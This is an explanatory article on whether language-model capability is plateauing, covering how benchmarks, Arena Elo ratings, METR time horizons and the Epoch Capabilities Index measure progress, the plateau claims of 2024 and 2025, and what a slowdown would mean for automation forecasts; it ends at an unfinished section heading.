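# Plateaus in Language-Model Capability and What a Slowdown Would Mean for Automation Forecasts

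## What a plateau in capability would be

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, such programs could not reliably write working software or answer hard science questions. Leading models now do both, and many forecasts of how much work they will automate assume that they will keep improving. A plateau would be a lasting slowdown in that improvement, up to a complete stop. One disappointing release is not a plateau, because the next may catch up with the earlier trend.

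According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, plausible paths to 2030 range from stagnation to rapid acceleration, with little consensus on which is most likely. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about terms, because people use "plateau" for several different things and models improve in several ways that need not slow down at the same time.

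### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its development starts with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous collection of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numerical settings inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers usually measure the effort in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

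Developers track pretraining with pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 2.3 for 10%. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text that the model has not seen, and lower is better.

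Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person choosing between two answers, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. Pretraining loss does not measure any of these abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL.

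A model's performance can also improve after training ends. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model that replied at once answered a sugar cube. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle, rejected both, and answered a coffee bean. The extra steps use more compute on every question. By allowing more of this inference-time compute, a developer can raise a model's performance without retraining it.

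The last ingredient is ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding or a harness. It gives the model tools such as a web browser, a file system and a memory, and runs it in a loop where it plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again. A model inside such a loop is an AI agent. In Raschka's summary, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

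### Four things people call a plateau

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "benchmark saturation" for the point at which models score so high on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, is saturated, with leading models scoring above 90%. Yet on Humanity's Last Exam, which its designers meant to be difficult for AI, the best scores rose by 30 percentage points within a year. Someone tracking only MMLU would have seen almost no change in scores during a year of rapid improvement.

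Capability itself can rise more slowly, and this is the sense that matters most for forecasts. The clearest recent example is in pretraining loss, one ingredient of capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The later drop shows that loss still had room to fall during the slow period, so the test was not saturated. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the set of unseen text was small and that measurement error could account for the curve's shape, but doubts that it does.

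OpenAI's finished models kept improving throughout. Mowshowitz reads the same data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the progress between them coming almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If that also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, progress would slow by roughly half if pretraining stopped improving.

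Capability can improve at different speeds in different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports that three of four measures had sped up. The fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools, stayed on a linear trend. The three that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. A slowdown could likewise affect some kinds of work and not others.

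Each extra dollar can also bring a smaller improvement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early estimate for models that write computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%, but a billion dollars would bring it only to about 80%, and a trillion to about 90%. Economists use the term diminishing returns when each further unit of input produces a smaller gain than the last. The estimate's weakness was that it held the method fixed. By the time CSET published it, users had already beaten those pass rates by finding better ways to apply existing models.

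Finally, the people who pay for AI may notice little benefit. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, when AI's test scores rose sharply. Executives could easily miss a small gain, however, and they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the following three years. The cause may also lie with the firms. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reported in November that businesses were spending billions of dollars on AI tools, but that most had not worked out what to do after giving them to staff.

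Any of these can happen alone. Scores on an easy test can reach the maximum without any change in the pace of model improvement, spending or workplace adoption. Capability growth could slow simply because investors stopped increasing their budgets, even if each extra dollar still bought as much improvement, hard tests still had room for higher scores, and employers were still finding new uses for existing models. Employers can see no benefit for years because reorganising a firm is slow. Diminishing returns without any slowdown is the case that confuses people most, and explaining it takes some arithmetic.

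### Falling returns and steady progress

Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a capability score. This is a simplification, but a similar regularity holds for loss, which falls roughly as a power of training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that OpenAI used this regularity to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. In the simplified case, a model with 1 unit of compute scores 50, one with 10 units scores 60, one with 100 scores 70 and one with 1,000 scores 80. The first 10-point gain takes 9 extra units, the next takes 90 and the third takes 900, so returns per unit fall steeply. But if developers multiply their compute by ten every year, the score rises by 10 points every year, and a chart of scores against time is a straight line.

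Developers have been multiplying their inputs at about that rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six a year. Together these are equivalent to a 10- to 30-fold annual increase in compute, which adds 10 to 15 points a year in the simplified example. If spending on compute stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same pace, the yearly gain would shrink to between 3 and 8 points. That would be a plateau in the sense of a lasting slowdown, though not a halt.

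So diminishing returns do not cause a plateau while the inputs keep growing exponentially, but they make progress depend on that growth, which is expensive. The report put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026 and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

### The shapes a curve can take

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount in each period, and exponential when it rises by the same proportion. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off towards a ceiling. In the numbers below, each curve starts at 1.

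| Period | Linear (adds 10 each period) | Exponential (doubles each period) | Sigmoid (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 | 72 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 91 |

Through period 4, the sigmoid and the exponential are so close that ordinary measurement error can hide the difference. By period 8, the difference is obvious. The sigmoid's inflection point comes between those periods, when it reaches 50, half its ceiling.

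The speed of exponential growth is usually stated as a doubling time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, applies this measure to time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. *METR Time Horizons* equates a doubling time of 7 months with growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one of 3.5 months with about 10 times a year. If a model can handle one-hour tasks and the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, its successors two years later would handle tasks of about 116 hours, close to three working weeks. If the doubling time instead returned to 7 months at the start of those two years, the figure would be about 11 hours. That would be a severe slowdown, and a forecaster who had counted on the faster rate would be badly wrong, but growth would still be exponential and the time horizon would still more than triple every year.

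### Tasks, jobs and automation

Automation forecasts also distinguish tasks from jobs. A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person is responsible for. An accounts clerk might enter invoices, chase missing paperwork, telephone suppliers and explain discrepancies to an auditor. If a model enters the invoices perfectly, the clerk still has a job, and probably spends more of it on the telephone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* made a similar distinction in February, finding that agents could finish a variety of software tasks with limited supervision, but could not do the range of complex work and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs.

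A second gap lies between a model being able to do a task and an employer handing the task over. Ability usually means passing a test at some success rate, often 50% or 80%, and an employer may need far more. If a piece of work has ten steps, a model completes each step 80% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, the finished work is right about one time in nine. At 99% per step, it is right nine times in ten. Tests also leave out much of what employers want. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, METR researchers found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. A task is automated when people have stopped doing it because a machine does it acceptably, and no benchmark score establishes that.

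Employers can therefore be slow to automate tasks while models improve quickly, or keep automating them after models stop improving. Anyone who relies on a forecast needs to know whether capability is now improving more slowly on measures where scores can still rise, whether a slowdown could be detected before it arrived, and how much of the expected automation a slowdown would delay and how much it would prevent.

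## How capability is measured, and when a measure flattens on its own

Researchers measure a model's capability indirectly, by setting tasks, counting successes or collecting votes, and converting the counts into a number. This conversion can make steady improvement look like a slowdown or a take-off. Most claims about plateaus rest on one of four numbers: a percentage score, a human-preference rating, a time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. A fifth, pretraining loss, covers only the first stage of training.

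### Percentage scores

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model gets right. It cannot go above 100% or below zero, so its curve flattens near those limits even when ability rises at a constant rate.

The bend is easiest to see through odds. A model that answers 88% of questions correctly has odds of 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is measured in logits and is about 2 here. Suppose a model starts by answering half the questions correctly and its ability then rises by one logit a year, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7 each year.

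| Year | Log-odds | Score | Score if 5% of the answer key is wrong | Log-odds of that lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 69.5% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 90.5% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 93.3% | 2.63 |

The model improves by the same amount every year, but its yearly score gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, so the score column alone makes progress appear to collapse after year 2. Scores can also make steady progress look as if it is accelerating sharply. In the four years before the table starts, the same model would have scored 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%.

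Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), recovers the straight line in the second column, but the estimates become noisier near the top of the test. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error is about 0.2 logits for a score near 50% and about 0.75 at 98%. The model gained only three questions between years 3 and 4, little more than chance variation could produce. Log-odds can show that a flat score near the top of a test is compatible with steady progress, but the test provides too little information there to confirm that progress was steady.

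Mistakes in the answer key cause a different problem because they lower the ceiling. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. The last two columns of the table show the effect on the improving model. Its log-odds now rise by 0.92 in the first year and only 0.38 in the fourth, so an analyst who converted the scores to log-odds would still report a slowdown. Dividing every score by the true ceiling would fix this, but someone would first have to find the wrong answers.

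Faulty benchmark questions are common enough to matter. Stanford HAI cites a review that put the rate of invalid questions at 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU and 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rate across all of GSM8K is probably much lower than 42%, because the chart's axis label, "Precision@50", suggests that the reviewers used a statistical method to pick the 50 most suspicious questions and then counted how many were faulty.

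SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real open-source software, shows how quickly scores can approach a benchmark's ceiling and how much the remaining gap depends on the measure used. On Stanford HAI's chart, the best result rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The same report gives lower raw scores of 63.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and 76.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that November, which left almost a quarter of the test unsolved.

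The step from 63.8% to 76.3% is a gain of 0.6 logits (units of log-odds) in under eight months, close to the pace in the table. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different companies. But if that pace continued, the score would be about 89% a year later and 96% the year after that. The yearly gain would shrink from 13 points to 7 even though the models were improving at the same rate in log-odds.

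Scores can also approach the maximum too early because of contamination, when a model's training data contains the test questions. Contamination raises the score without a matching rise in ability, leaving less room for real improvements to raise it later. In 2025, critics said Meta may have trained Llama 4 on benchmark data, which Meta disputed.

Even a perfect test would not show how much a given gain in score matters. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts for an aircraft's autopilot, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on a few of its attempts would already be transformative. Lewis considers a higher score decent evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better.

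### Human-preference rankings

One way to avoid a ceiling is to compare models with each other. On Arena, a public website, people put a question to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, on the Elo scale. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected share of votes for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)).

With a 25-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.0625), or 0.866, so the expected share is 1 / 1.866, about 54%. A 100-point lead gives 64%. The formula is the logistic curve from the previous example in different units, with one logit equal to about 174 points.

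Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from four companies were rated within 25 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. At those ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. A year earlier, the gap between first and fourth was about 97 points. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough to win about three votes in four.

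This bunching shows that competitors have caught up with each other, which can happen while all of them improve quickly, so it doesn't show that models have stopped improving. The leader's progress is a better test. The top rating rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, so the newer leader would win about 74% of votes against the older one. That seems a small margin for a period in which the time horizon on software tasks grew from about four minutes to about twelve hours. The margin is probably small because the older model could already answer many of the questions people ask Arena well. When both answers are good, people vote according to taste, so extra ability stops earning votes even though the rating scale has no maximum.

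Small gaps in the ranking are also hard to trust. A 25-point lead is two standard errors from a tie only after roughly 800 direct votes. Developers' behaviour adds a bias that more votes would not remove. Singh and colleagues argued in a 2025 analysis, summarised by Stanford HAI, that companies can test or swap model variants outside the public record. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good variants whose measured ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and publishes only the best result. On average, that rating will be about 15 points too high, which is more than the gap between first and third place in March 2026. The same analysis found that training on more Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena, so part of a high rating may reflect adaptation to the site.

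Lewis defends Elo as one of the few scales with a real meaning, because a given gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning. Those odds can mislead when people treat them as a measure of something else. For example, the best chess engines never lose to a human, but few people would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess.

### How a time horizon is computed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon. Unlike a percentage score, it has no fixed maximum, because someone can always write a longer task.

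The calculation starts with how long people take to complete the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI agent and try to finish as fast as they can, and an automatic scorer checks whether they succeeded. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across the whole suite.

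Next the model attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and passes or fails each time. Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, and METR fits a curve to that relationship:

logit p = a − b log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs in minutes, a is higher for more capable models, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the t at which b log2(t) equals a. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, which gives log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the t at which b log2(t) equals a − 1.39.

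A model with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, because 3.6 divided by 0.6 is 6 and a task six doublings longer than one minute takes 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, because 2.21 divided by 0.6 is 3.7 and 2 to the power 3.7 is about 13. If the model gains one logit of ability over a year, as in the table of percentage scores, a rises to 4.6 and the 50% horizon rises to about 203 minutes. That is 3.2 times as long, or a doubling every 7.2 months. A model whose percentage score was flattening towards 98% would therefore show a time horizon growing exponentially, with a doubling time close to the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

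A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The agent's chance of success varies between tasks of that length and is not 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human time is that of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so somebody who already knew the code would be faster.

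The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so its two ends cannot change independently. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes shallower. METR acknowledges that the 80% horizon can then fall even if the model has not become worse at any task.

### How the task suite ran out

A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR replaced its suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured how long people took on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

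The revision lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the set of models was largely the same. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a small share to a switch of testing software. The long-run doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

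Models began to exhaust the larger suite within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was far longer than any task METR had, since none exceeded 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software-engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to be longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

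Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon does not flatten when its test saturates. The horizon is the task length at which a fitted success curve crosses 50%, and failures on long tasks determine where that happens. As those failures become rare, the crossing point moves towards lengths at which the test has no tasks, and the estimate becomes larger and less certain. In the spring of 2026, a forecaster could not have told whether the top models had plateaued, because an interval of 5 to 66 hours fits a sharp acceleration as well as almost no progress since Opus 4.5, whose horizon was a little over five hours.

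In March, METR (2026) showed that the Opus 4.6 time horizon depended strongly on details that should not matter much. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon also dropped, from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. A few failures on very short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

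In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What the re-analyses found

The human times are a weak point, since people differ widely in how long they need. The March note estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation instead of treating each human time as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times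 for all tasks were too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

If every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would double, but the slope of the trend line would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced one by giving harder tasks to stronger people, though outsiders lack the data to check. In that case, long tasks would look shorter than they are, recent models would have longer horizons than METR reported, and growth would have been faster than the chart shows. The revision to Time Horizon 1.1 also had an uneven effect, moving the estimated horizons of weak and strong models in opposite directions.

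Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the straight line in METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. They refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks with a flexible curve, and it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did.

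Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI even though they take people very different amounts of time. Outside that range the curve is close to a straight line. A model that can do the three-minute tasks is close to doing the thirty-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold rise, takes a much larger gain in ability. If ability rose steadily, the horizon would grow quickly through the flat stretch and more slowly after it, even though the models' rate of improvement had not changed. The flat stretch probably also helps explain why the two GPT-4 estimates moved so far in the January revision, since both lie between 3 and 9 minutes, where a slight change in measured ability shifts the horizon a lot.

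Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability on this suite, but the hours on its vertical axis are a rougher measure. They also warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may include new flat or steep stretches. A steep stretch would make the horizon stall while ability kept rising.

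Their study also shows that repeated attempts at a task add less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A model that fails a task once usually keeps failing it, so testing a wider variety of tasks is more informative than adding runs.

Estimates of the 80% horizon disagree the most. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published figures are about ten times too long, because tasks that take people the same time differ widely in difficulty for a model. By contrast, the alternative curves in the March note left recent models' 80% horizons unchanged or raised them, at most to about double. The two analyses make different assumptions about how tasks vary, and the suite has too few tasks of each length to show which is right. The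 length of task a model can do dependably could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth of the published figure to about twice that figure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one family of tasks, mostly software. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Lewis sets out the formula:

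score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ converts log-odds to a percentage. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. Epoch's procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the published scores.

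The index deals with the ceiling problem. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, both with α equal to 1. A model with a capability of 3 scores 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Its successor, one unit better, scores 98% and 73%. The gain is 3 points on the easy test and 23 on the hard one, but one unit on the index in either case. Researchers can add harder tests as scores on the old ones near their maximum, and they can compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests.

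Time horizons are easy to grasp because they are expressed in hours of work. An ECI score doesn't correspond to any amount of work, so nobody can turn it into a list of tasks that a model can do. The index's zero and scale are conventions. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version and scores 150 on the current one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the current version, so a gain of 10 points is half the distance between those two models.

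The index's precision also varies along its scale. Epoch AI re-estimates the index on 500 resampled versions of the data and reports 90% intervals. The interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 148.6 to 150.8, while the interval for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Part of the difference comes from how the index is built, because uncertainty is smallest near the two fixed points and grows away from them. Still, the newest models, which matter most for detecting a slowdown, have some of the least certain scores among recent releases.

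Lewis's main objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If capability growth slowed while test designers wrote benchmarks that distinguished ever finer differences, scores on the new tests would still climb briskly. The α term corrects for this only if every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shape, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the data show the order of the models but not the distances between them. Lewis concedes that the broad picture would barely change, since plotting the models' ranks gives nearly the same chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. The index is therefore good evidence that models are still getting better, but weaker evidence that the pace has changed, since a change of pace depends on the distances between models.

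The ECI and the time horizon also give very different impressions of the same releases. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose from 150.0 to 155.0, a fifth of the distance it had covered between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from a little over 5 hours to 12, a larger gain in hours than all earlier models had made together. The two charts are compatible because, under METR's formula, a steady rise in ability multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor each year, so a straight line on the index corresponds to an exponential curve on METR's chart. A real slowdown would appear on the index as fewer points a year and on METR's chart as a longer doubling time.

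## Reported plateaus from 2024 to 2026 and what followed them

A claim that models have stopped improving is also a forecast about the next models, so anyone can check it a year later. Commentators made this claim prominently twice, in November 2024 and August 2025. The table shows how the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed in three twelve-month periods, using data Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026.

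| Period | Best score at the start | Best score at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to August 2024 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.8 |
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 20.0 |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 12.5 |

The first wave of plateau claims followed a year of very small gains, and the second came just at the end of the year that had the fastest gains of the three.

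### November 2024: smaller gains from bigger models

In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing less improvement in their next models than they had hoped. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarised the reports on 26 November. Reuters gave three reasons: the companies had nearly run out of human-written text to train on, rising costs were bringing disappointing results, and energy shortages had set back training. Bloomberg added that OpenAI had moved its Orion model into the later stages of training but was not ready to release it. Outsiders could not test these claims because the models were unreleased.

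Public benchmark scores gave the reports some support. Claude 3 Opus, the best model of early 2024, scored 126.5 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-4 had scored a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130 in June. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the true gain over the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nine points.

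OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6, two points above the trend line for models that answer without reasoning first. But o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scored 136.6, within the margin of error of GPT-4.5's score.

OpenAI had therefore shown a way around the problem two months before the press described it. Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, told Tech Brew that performance from pretraining looked saturated but that later training still had a great deal of room. The Chinese developer DeepSeek soon provided an example. Its DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, built from the same pretrained model and released in January 2025, scored 139.7. The later training alone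 had added 6.6 points, about as much as the whole frontier had been gaining in a year. Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration of o3, the successor to o1, went well beyond what observers had expected, although the version later released to customers was less impressive.

The press reports were right that pretraining had stalled, as loss figures OpenAI published two years later confirmed. But AI as a whole was still improving, which became clear within weeks of the reports. The best ECI score rose 16 points between November 2024 and November 2025, compared with 10 the year before, and o1-mini alone had accounted for most of those 10.

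### August 2025: disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two weeks later Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether existing AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He pointed out that GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the new model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

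Newport also argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because their developers pretrained larger models on more text, and that this approach had stopped producing such gains. Companies had turned to further training after pretraining, which Newport compared to tuning a car that had already left the factory. In Newport's view, this raised scores on particular tests but could not bring back the large leaps of earlier years.

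GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly the 150.1 that Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models gives for that date. Newport could not have seen that line, because Epoch AI fitted it partly to later releases, but GPT-5's 24-point gain over GPT-4 was visible at the time. Nine other models had set records in between, each accounting for part of that gain, and GPT-5 was only 2.5 points better than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. When companies release a model every few weeks, a numbered flagship can look weak even though progress is fast.

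The petition is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o scored about 129, so people who moved from it to GPT-5 got a model that scored about 21 points higher, yet thousands of them wanted the old model back. They evidently cared about qualities that the index does not measure.

METR's time horizons gave the sceptics somewhat more support. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, compared GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. The rise from o3 to GPT-5 took 113 days, a doubling time of about 200 days, which is close to the long-run average of seven months. The 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25.

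Someone replying to tdo called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that forecasters had published in April. The scenario's chart included a projection that the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. The criticism held up, because the best model of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had only about a 50% chance of completing five-hour tasks, and a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. The same person wrongly expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year. By mid-November, Gemini 3 Pro had scored three points higher on the ECI, and in December GPT-5.2 Pro scored two points higher still.

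Two releases are too few to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, and its time horizon on METR's original tasks was about twice as long, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. In January 2026 METR introduced revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about three and a half hours. On those tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's, which implies a doubling time of about six months. Whether growth appears to have sped up or continued at nearly its old rate therefore depends on which tasks are used.

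Over the following year the ECI record rose by 12.5 points, down from 20 the year before, though part of that earlier gain came from the one-off jump that reasoning models brought. A modest forecast of slower progress would therefore have been correct on this index. Newport suggested something much stronger, yet 12.5 points is more than three times the gain in the year to August 2024. Newport was right about pretraining, and right that later training had produced more focused gains, since the fastest progress came in programming and mathematics. But Newport wrongly treated a release that felt small as evidence that the following ones would be small too.

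### Greenblatt's longer timelines

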